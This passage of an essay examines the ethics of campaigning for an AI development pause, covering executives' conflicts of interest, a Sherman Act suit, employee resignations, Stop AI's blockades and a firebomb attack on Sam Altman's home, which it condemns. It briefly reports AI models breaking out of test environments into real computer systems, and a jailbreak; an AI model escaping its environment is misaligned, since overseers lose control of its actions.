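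Miles raised a tactical objection to using several arguments, which is that opponents can answer the weakest and appear to have won. Elmore doubted that this mattered much outside formal debate, since there were many good reasons for a pause. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports her view. It describes focus groups from the summer of 2026 in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions as they listened to messages. Engagious found that a case for safety rules worked with men and women on both sides if it began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, went on to the Hugging Face incident and ended with future catastrophes. The groups were small, and the test measured support for "guardrails", not for a pause. But the order is honest, because the speaker gets to the danger that worries her most and the audience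 can see how she got there.

### Frightening people

*Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) responded to Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared. The claim in the title is plausible, because people who hear the head of an AI company ask for a slowdown may well conclude that things are worse than they thought. But Gardels gives no measurements of anxiety, and it would be hard to separate the effect of Amodei's admission from the effect of the incidents that led to it.

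Trippenbach and colleagues expect a different reaction. They cite a psychological theory that people reminded of death defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding on to their existing beliefs. If people usually responded to talk of extinction this way, the stories Hoes and Gilardi used should have had no effect or the opposite effect.

Even if Gardels is right, a campaigner has the same duties as a doctor who finds a tumour. The doctor should tell her patient, although the news will make him anxious, because he has decisions to make. She would wrong him if she exaggerated the tumour or didn't explain what he could do. The anxiety a campaigner causes is a real harm, especially to children, and a reason to avoid gruesome detail that adds nothing to the argument, but it doesn't justify her or a company in hiding the danger.

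A good talk may cause overconfidence more often than panic. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for 35, and then took audience questions. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

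Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It may also mean that an hour with a persuasive speaker makes newcomers more confident than what they learned justifies. The survey can't show which, since it had no control group and people who go to a talk with such a title are not typical.

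A campaigner could also easily mislead people with these results. She could truthfully say that the median estimate of the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But they chose from seven broad ranges, so a few changed answers could move the median by 20 points. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61 per cent gave the same answer as before.

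## Advocates who work in or profit from the industry

Soares had a book to sell when he spoke at Harvard. Dario Amodei had far more at stake when he called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, because Anthropic was about to go public. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who also run AI companies, agreed with him. A listener who suspects their motives needs to know whether the warning is true, whether the speakers believe it, and whether they should hold the power their proposal would give them.

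Suppose a heating engineer tells a woman that her boiler may explode, and offers to sell her a new one. He may be right even if he only wants the sale, or wrong even if he is honest. She can find out by asking an engineer who has nothing to sell. Even if he is honest and right, he should not decide which boilers the town may use.

### What an interested warning is worth

Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the boiler is dangerous. An engineer with nothing to sell would warn the owners of 80 per cent of dangerous boilers and 10 per cent of safe ones, so his warning should raise her estimate to 67 per cent. If the salesman warns the same share of owners of dangerous boilers but half the owners of safe ones, his warning should raise it to only 29 per cent. If he warns every owner, she learns nothing from his warning and should stay at 20 per cent. His interest in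 a sale makes his warning weaker evidence of danger, but it is not evidence that the boiler is safe.

A warning from the boiler's manufacturer would be different, because the manufacturer loses money by giving one. If it warns the owners of 40 per cent of dangerous boilers and 2 per cent of safe ones, its warning should raise her credence that the boiler is dangerous to 83 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether the heads of AI companies gain or lose by warning about AI.

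Some critics think these advocates benefit from their own warnings. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that repeats an industry's boasts in the form of dangers. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) applies the term to the industry's own warnings, which he calls "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". On this view, saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Quartz had earlier made a milder version of the charge, writing that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

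Jones singles out Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. Coxon is a poor example, because he told the public that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, which is unlikely to work as advertising for the company. Jones's claim that the old fears of losing control have not come to pass was out of date by October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. His complaint that journalists repeated percentages without asking where they came from is stronger.

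### What the warnings have cost

Executives who warn about the dangers of AI only as advertising would never accept losses because of those dangers, but executives who believe their warnings sometimes would, even when their rivals avoided such losses.

Merely warning about AI's dangers seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The company acknowledged existential risks in its prospectus, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, and investors still bought about $81 billion of its shares in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, since American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks. The sale shows that the warnings did not frighten investors away, but not that they attracted any, since Anthropic was also making a profit and leading the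 race.

OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's delay to its next model were greater sacrifices, because they lost the companies time against their competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, partly supports it. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with some admirable acts "at substantial cost", and calls others deeply disappointing. But Anthropic set itself a much shorter waiting period than Amodei recommended for the industry, which suggests how much it was willing to sacrifice alone.

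A company that publicly describes its product as a potential weapon also risks the government treating it as one. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos models were so good at finding security flaws that it would let only selected organisations use them. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt thought this was probably somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution. In June the Trump administration put export controls on two newly released models, and Anthropic shut off access to both. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, so the warnings may have had nothing to do with the controls.

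Asking everyone to slow down is weaker evidence of sincerity than slowing down alone, because a joint slowdown can be profitable. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year and spend $6 billion of it on a new model to keep up with the other, which leaves each with $4 billion. If both skip a year's model, their customers have nowhere better to go, and each company keeps the full $10 billion. If only one skips it, that company may lose customers. The executives could therefore want a joint slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant to reassure people, but they can't infer much about how worried he is from his support for a plan that costs his company so little.

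Anthropic's success doesn't show that Dario Amodei is insincere. He thinks a leading developer can lead its rivals to adopt safer practices, because talented people choose to work there and rivals copy whatever attracted them. Someone who believed this would want Anthropic to win customers, as would someone who cared only about money. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

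Even a large sacrifice would show only that an advocate believed the warning, not that it was correct. For example, people have sold their houses because a preacher told them when the world would end.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Delaying the sale would not by itself have made any model safer, though the money will presumably help pay for more powerful ones.

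Karpf's main objection would apply even if Amodei owned no shares. He thinks an industry should not write its own rules, and that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei compares the proposed outside evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the banks admit those supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if the company's backers match the salaries, the evaluators will depend on the backers. He is reminded of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

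Anthropic's conduct gives Karpf some support. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that the company had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing. A company can't dismiss a government institute as it could an evaluator it had invited in. The law Amodei outlined in November partly answers Karpf, because it would make evaluators compulsory for every frontier developer. But it matters who writes the details of such a law. Mowshowitz judged that a leaked Anthropic draft bill was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

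It is therefore consistent to accept Amodei's warning and reject his plan. Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) took roughly this position two days after his essay. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group, said that people can't trust the industry to regulate itself, or trust much of anything "these self-interested billionaires" say, but should take the technology's dangers seriously. This position makes sense because the billionaires aren't the only source of evidence. Scientists outside the companies give similar warnings, and anyone can read about the summer's break-ins.

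Greer wants legislators to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid entrenching the largest companies or undermining open-source models. Protecting open-source models could conflict with a pause. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a pause that exempted open models would leave a large gap.

### People who gain from speed

Opponents of a pause have interests too. Masnick noticed that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models seemed relaxed when President Trump restricted two of them. If they objected to government control itself, they should have objected both times. Their inconsistency is a reason to doubt their sincerity, but bad regulation would do harm whether or not they are sincere.

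Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports independent evaluators but also wants companies to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI". Microsoft would profit from this because it sells AI to businesses. Nadella added that a "handful of entities" must not control the technology. Karpf and Greer make a similar point, and it is no less true when a competitor makes it.

Trump stands to gain political credit from fast growth and an American lead. He and his officials have also given opposite accounts of the companies' motives. He asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration called their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Both accounts could be right, because regulation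 and an exemption are different things. But if regulation would ruin the companies, their request for it deserves more trust, as the boiler manufacturer's warning did.

An opponent of a pause can also show that he is sincere by accepting a possible loss. An investor who is sure that AI is safe should expect to lose little from a conditional pause, since he believes no model will ever reach the threshold that would trigger it. If he still refuses to support one, he may distrust the people who would run the tests. That is a respectable reason, but he should say so.

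A sick person who opposes a pause has a different kind of interest from someone who works in or profits from the industry. A decision about a pause should weigh the sick person's chance of a cure, so it would be unfair to treat that chance merely as a source of bias.

Beijing dismissed the September appeals as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to a TechRadar article also called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had some reason for suspicion. Amodei warned in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wants the United States to keep its export controls. To a reader in China, this looks like a plan for everyone to slow down while America stays ahead. China, which is behind, also has something to gain by rejecting the plan. But according to White, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned at about the same time that AI could threaten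 the Communist Party. This suggests Beijing objects more to who would benefit from the slowdown than to the idea that AI is dangerous. A campaigner who wants Chinese support should ask for limits that bind both countries equally, and avoid presenting Amodei's plan as her own.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

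The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on the pace of AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, supposedly because cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The court held that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous should take the argument to Congress.

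The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind some weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If the court agrees, executives who ask for permission openly will be worse off than those who keep quiet.

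The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. Lehane's remark could do more damage, depending on what the companies discussed, because sharing a method for containing a model is very different from agreeing on when to release it. The case is at an early stage, with no reported ruling by the beginning of December 2026.

The requested antitrust waiver has little support. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer who advises on competition law, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

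Most of the specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. Many would welcome guidance, such as a letter from the Justice Department on whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept out competitors. The specialists' opposition is more credible because the Chamber, which consulted them, lobbies for business, and an exemption would favor businesses.

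A pause ordered by Congress would avoid most of these problems. The companies would obey a law instead of making a deal, and their executives would not set the terms. Campaigners therefore have better reason to ask for a law than to support the companies' request for a waiver.

### Speaking, signing or leaving

Employees of AI companies know things the public doesn't, and they usually have less to gain from a slowdown than their employers do. They can speak up while still employed, sign a joint statement, or leave.

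Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and he denied that they were a "marketing stunt". Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei's essay on pacing came out four days after the resignation, which may have hastened its publication, though he gave other reasons.

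The business ethicist Richard De George held that an employee may go public about a product if it threatens serious harm and her superiors have failed to act on her concerns. He thought she had a duty to do so only if she also had evidence that would convince an impartial outsider and good reason to think that speaking out would work. Coxon revealed no secret, and his superiors had said much the same in public. He added the testimony of someone who had done the work and was willing to give up his job over it, though he may have kept shares he already owned. By De George's standard, he was probably free to speak but not obliged to. An employee with proof that her company had concealed a model's escape would have a much stronger duty.

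Employees give up less by signing a joint statement than by resigning, and a company can't easily punish more than a thousand people, but signing still carries some risk. The subscribers' lawyers cite the July employees' statement as an early sign of coordination, even though the signatories had asked the government to act.

In October Bengio (2026) published an open letter asking staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He does not condemn those who stay, and accepts that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes gives way to the goal of releasing the next model. He says he dismissed colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He rejects the argument that a responsible company, or the United States, has to win the race.

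Bengio also has a stake. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he uses the letter to recruit for it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero has no shareholders, but it needs the people he is urging to resign. He says so openly, so readers can take that into account.

The usual reply to Bengio is that careful people do more good by staying in the industry. Joe Benton's *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They believe that less conscientious people will take their company's place if it stops, and that they may take part in enormous harm if it continues.

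The strength of the argument for staying depends partly on the job. Suppose a safety researcher's work lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten in a million, and her replacement's would lower it by six. Her staying then lowers it by four more than if she left the post to her replacement. If she could lower it by five at an outside evaluator that can't otherwise fill the post, she should go. The argument is much weaker for a pretraining researcher like Coxon, because his work makes models more capable, and if the company replaced him with someone slower, the danger would arrive later.

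The value of resigning in protest depends partly on how many others have already left. The public learns very little from the fiftieth resignation compared with the first, and by then there may be nobody left inside the company to object to a reckless launch. Hubinger's high estimate of the risk carries more weight because he still works at Anthropic.

High salaries give advocates who stay in the industry a reason to believe that staying is right, and Bengio's history shows how easily a researcher can convince himself of what he wants to believe. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign, such as a launch over the safety team's objections, and giving the note to a friend who will hold her to it.

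### What speakers should disclose

An audience can take a speaker's interests into account only if it knows about them. The same rules should apply whether the speaker wants AI development to go faster or slower.

| Speaker | What the audience needs to know |
|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | The shares he holds, how his plan would affect competitors, and what his company will do if nobody joins it |
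| Current or former employee | Any shares, any agreement that limits what she may say, and her next job |
| Outside evaluator | Who pays, who can end the contract, and whether the evaluator may publish without the company's permission |
| Investor or company opposed to a pause | Money invested in AI, chips and data centres |
| Campaign group | Its main donors, and any income from books or speeches |

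Benton has moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an evaluator that Amodei named as a possible watchdog over companies like Anthropic. His experience will make him better at the job, but readers of any report he writes on Anthropic should know that he used to work there.

Companies also need to disclose facts about their models, because the public can't check a warning without them. Benton wants companies to report how fast capabilities are improving, how close they are to AI that improves itself, and every serious accident or near miss. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

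Declaring an interest does not remove its influence. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure by AI companies could go wrong in the same way unless somebody they can't dismiss checks what they say.

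## Protest, law-breaking and violence

Jacob Coxon gave up his job in protest against the AI companies. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, sat in front of the chained doors of OpenAI's headquarters and went to jail for it. If the companies are risking eight billion lives, a petition can seem feeble, and a campaigner has to decide what else the danger would justify.

Most protest is lawful. In 2025, for example, Guido Reichstadter held a lawful 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand a meeting with Dario Amodei. Civil disobedience breaks a law openly to change people's minds. Sabotage damages property to stop work or make it more expensive. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September 2026 and left graffiti that called on people to "burn the data centers". Violence against people is worse still,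 but a saboteur can easily hurt someone by accident, because a building that looks empty at night may have a cleaner in it.

### Blockading OpenAI

Kaufmyn and Reichstadter belong to Stop AI, a small group formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California. In KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), its interim leader described it as "a nonviolent activist group" that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Its members repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors, starting in October 2024. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* describes the blockade of Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed. The protesters announced their plan through a bullhorn, locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door and sat down. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

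John Rawls gave the best-known account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change a law or policy, by people who respect the legal system enough to accept the penalty. In a nearly just society he thought it was normally justified on three conditions:

1. The protest is against a substantial and clear injustice.
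2. Legal appeals to the majority have failed.
3. The groups with equally good reasons to break the law are not so many that respect for the law would collapse if they all did.

The blockade fits the definition well. It was open and harmed nobody, and Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences". Stop AI drew about twenty people to its rallies, so it was also no threat to the legal system.

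The first two conditions are harder to meet. Rawls wanted protesters to concentrate on injustices that the majority could recognise, such as denying people the vote, and leave disputes about economic policy to ordinary politics. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a hundred, so it is not clear in this way. Stop AI can answer that exposing people to a grave risk without their consent is unjust even if nobody knows the exact risk. This is a good answer if the danger is credible. As for legal appeals, California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill only weeks before the first blockades. The governor vetoed it, but a veto doesn't prove that legislators won't listen. Rawls did allow people to skip the legal route in extreme cases, and Kaufmyn, who saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, would say that this was one.

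The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee sets a less demanding standard for civil disobedience in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). She defines it as deliberately breaking the law to communicate a sincere conviction and bring about lasting change. The protester must be trying to reach other people rather than simply coerce them, but she need not give notice, accept punishment willingly or avoid every kind of force. Brownlee also thinks people have a moral right to such protest even when they are mistaken. The blockade easily meets her standard, because locking a closed office could not stop a training run and makes sense only as a message. Neither philosopher's account would have covered secretly cutting the power to a data centre, because the protesters would have been trying to impose a halt without persuading anyone.

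Others have since used similar tactics. In August 2026, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

### The trial

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. This defence excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. In California the defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that she reasonably believed her act was necessary. Kaufmyn's legal team subpoenaed Sam Altman, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter, testified as an expert witness.

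In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors were not convinced that the danger justified breaking the law. Her lawyer said that the judge then dismissed the business charge on First Amendment grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

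Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end", in the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. Her statement makes a chain on a closed office sound more dangerous than it was. Stop AI had hoped the trial would put the threat of extinction before a jury of ordinary people, but we can infer little from the verdict about what the jurors thought of that threat. A juror could have believed everything Russell said and still voted to convict, because the protesters had a lawful alternative a few feet away and the chain did nothing to prevent extinction.

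After the trial, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning to the city's legislators, since "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The change is sensible, but it suggests that the group still had legal options when it locked the doors.

### Threats and attacks

Sam Kirchner, the man with the bullhorn at the February blockade, had co-founded Stop AI. According to the group, he assaulted a fellow member in November 2025, and he and the group parted. Stop AI contacted the police and OpenAI because its members feared that he might attack the company. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed he had made. He missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The next day Stop AI warned publicly that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, and added that its members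 still cared about him. No attack followed. He was still missing in July 2026, so no court had tested these allegations.

Somebody attacked Altman's home on 10 April 2026. An FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at the property before four in the morning and set fire to a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The police found him with kerosene and a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies, listed names and addresses, and discussed "our impending extinction".

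Moreno-Gama faces federal charges and two state counts of attempted murder (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026) and is presumed innocent. New details about his mental health emerged in July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Gunfire also struck Altman's home a few days after the fire (Barr, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, 2026), but that alone does not establish a motive.

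The main campaign groups condemned the attack. The movement's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and disclosed that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI both said that the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

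A group gives up very little by condemning an attack afterwards, so these statements are only modest evidence of what its members believe. Stop AI's warning about Kirchner is stronger evidence, because the group drew national attention to its own co-founder as a possible danger.

### From extinction to violence

Some critics think that violence follows from what the campaigners believe. The argument they attribute to the movement goes like this:

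1. Frontier AI will soon kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Anything that would prevent this is justified.
3. Violence against the people building it would prevent this.
4. So violence against them is justified.

Critics often cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike to enforce an international agreement. Such a strike could kill people and start a war, so it would need a very strong justification. But supporting it doesn't commit anyone to supporting private violence, just as people who want the police to arrest burglars, by force if necessary, don't usually want private citizens to shoot them.

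The third step is the easiest to reject. If an attacker killed the head of one company, the board would appoint another, the models would still exist, and rival companies would carry on. The attack could also damage the lawful campaign. The movement in the earlier example had a 1 per cent chance of winning a pause that would halve a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If an attack lowered that chance to 0.9 per cent, it would raise the risk of catastrophe by one in 20,000, or 400,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Someone who appeals to enormous stakes to justify an attack also has to count them against it, because they make a counterproductive attack much worse.

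The first step assumes more certainty than most campaigners have. For violence to help, even a campaigner who thinks extinction is likely would also have to be right that the attack would prevent it, that no peaceful method would, and that the attack would not make matters worse. People have been very sure of such judgements and turned out to be wrong. An attacker also needs nobody's agreement, so the unilateralist's curse applies fully. If each of 10,000 supporters had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that he must kill someone, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. No supporter should therefore treat his own certainty as sufficient grounds for violence.

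These replies leave open what to do if violence would work. Most people believe that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, even if nobody would find out. The five lives don't outweigh the visitor's right not to be killed, so the second step is false as it stands. A defender of violence might say that an AI executive is more like a gunman than a visitor. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Stop AI's supporters that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". He was urging non-violent action, but most people think they may shoot a gunman who is about to fire, so his comparison could also be used to defend violence.

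Defensive killing is justified only if the threat is imminent, killing would stop it, and nothing less would. The threat from an executive whose company may build a dangerous system next year is not imminent, and a legislature could stop him without killing. The security guard at his gate is not threatening anyone, so killing the guard would not be justified as defence either.

Some philosophers who believe in a right not to be killed think it gives way when the alternative is bad enough, and extinction is the obvious example. But anyone who relies on this exception would need to know that a killing was both necessary and sufficient to save humanity, and nobody knows that in the case of AI. A campaigner also has good reason to treat non-violence as a fixed rule. If she rejected murder only because it wouldn't work, she would have to reconsider whenever the odds changed, and the people she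 criticises would be right to fear her.

Sabotage that injures no one violates weaker rights than violence against people does, so it is easier to defend in principle. But companies can replace chips, and they would probably respond with more guards and more secrecy. That would make it harder for outsiders to inspect their work, and most plans for a pause require such inspections.

### Radical and moderate groups

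Radicals might still help the cause by making moderates look more reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, published in 2022. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, alongside another group whose tactics or aims varied. Although its description never changed, the moderate group received more support when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical aims did not have this effect.

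A survey of a real protest found something similar. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest, and support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The survey had no control group, so something other than the protest may have caused part of this small rise.

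Violence can also hurt the wider movement. In May 2016, riots broke out in Barcelona during a survey. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people interviewed before the riots began with those interviewed afterwards. They found that the violence had reduced support for 15-M, a Spanish protest movement against austerity, by about 12 percentage points, though committed supporters hardly changed their minds.

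These results are compatible if radicals help moderates only when the public can tell them apart. The public may find it hard to distinguish PauseAI from Stop AI, since their names are similar and appeared together in the news after the attack on Altman's home, although the suspect belonged to neither group. None of the studies was about AI, and people's opinions of Friends of the Earth are weak evidence of how Congress would vote. The studies give campaigners some reason to tolerate an open blockade by another group, but no reason to hope that group does anything worse.

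### What listeners do

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after the attack, Jenkins asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. If she meant predictions of catastrophe, campaigners are not the only people who make them. Altman used the phrase "lights out for all of us", which Kaufmyn cited as one of her reasons for blocking his doors.

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), an American state may punish someone for advocating violence only if she intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Saying "everyone will die" falls far short of that standard. But a speaker who stays within the law can still share some moral responsibility for any violence that follows.

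In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to publish in a newspaper the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that they might deserve punishment for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A speaker facing a mob can see what the words are likely to cause, but someone posting online often can't see who is listening. If one listener in ten million is ready to attack someone, a post that reaches 100 million people will reach about ten of them.

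A campaigner shouldn't keep quiet just because someone might respond to her warning with violence. If everyone followed that rule, nobody could warn the public about any grave danger. An attacker makes his own decision and bears most of the blame. The speaker can fairly be blamed only for the danger she could have avoided without weakening the warning. Before the attack on Sam Altman, the suspect had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" (eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*). A campaigner might use almost the same words to advertise a march. She would do better to name the act she wants, such as writing to a senator, and to say in the same speech that she rejects violence.

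A campaigner should also direct her anger at decisions and laws, and be careful about what she says of individuals. Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! from jail that the heads of the companies "don't care about us" and care only about becoming immortal (*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*). She can't know that, and listeners who believe it may decide that trying to persuade them is pointless. "Altman should not be allowed to make this decision" is just as forceful, and it directs attention to changing the law. A campaigner should never publish an executive's home address, and an organiser who hears a supporter talk about weapons should call the police, as Stop AI did.
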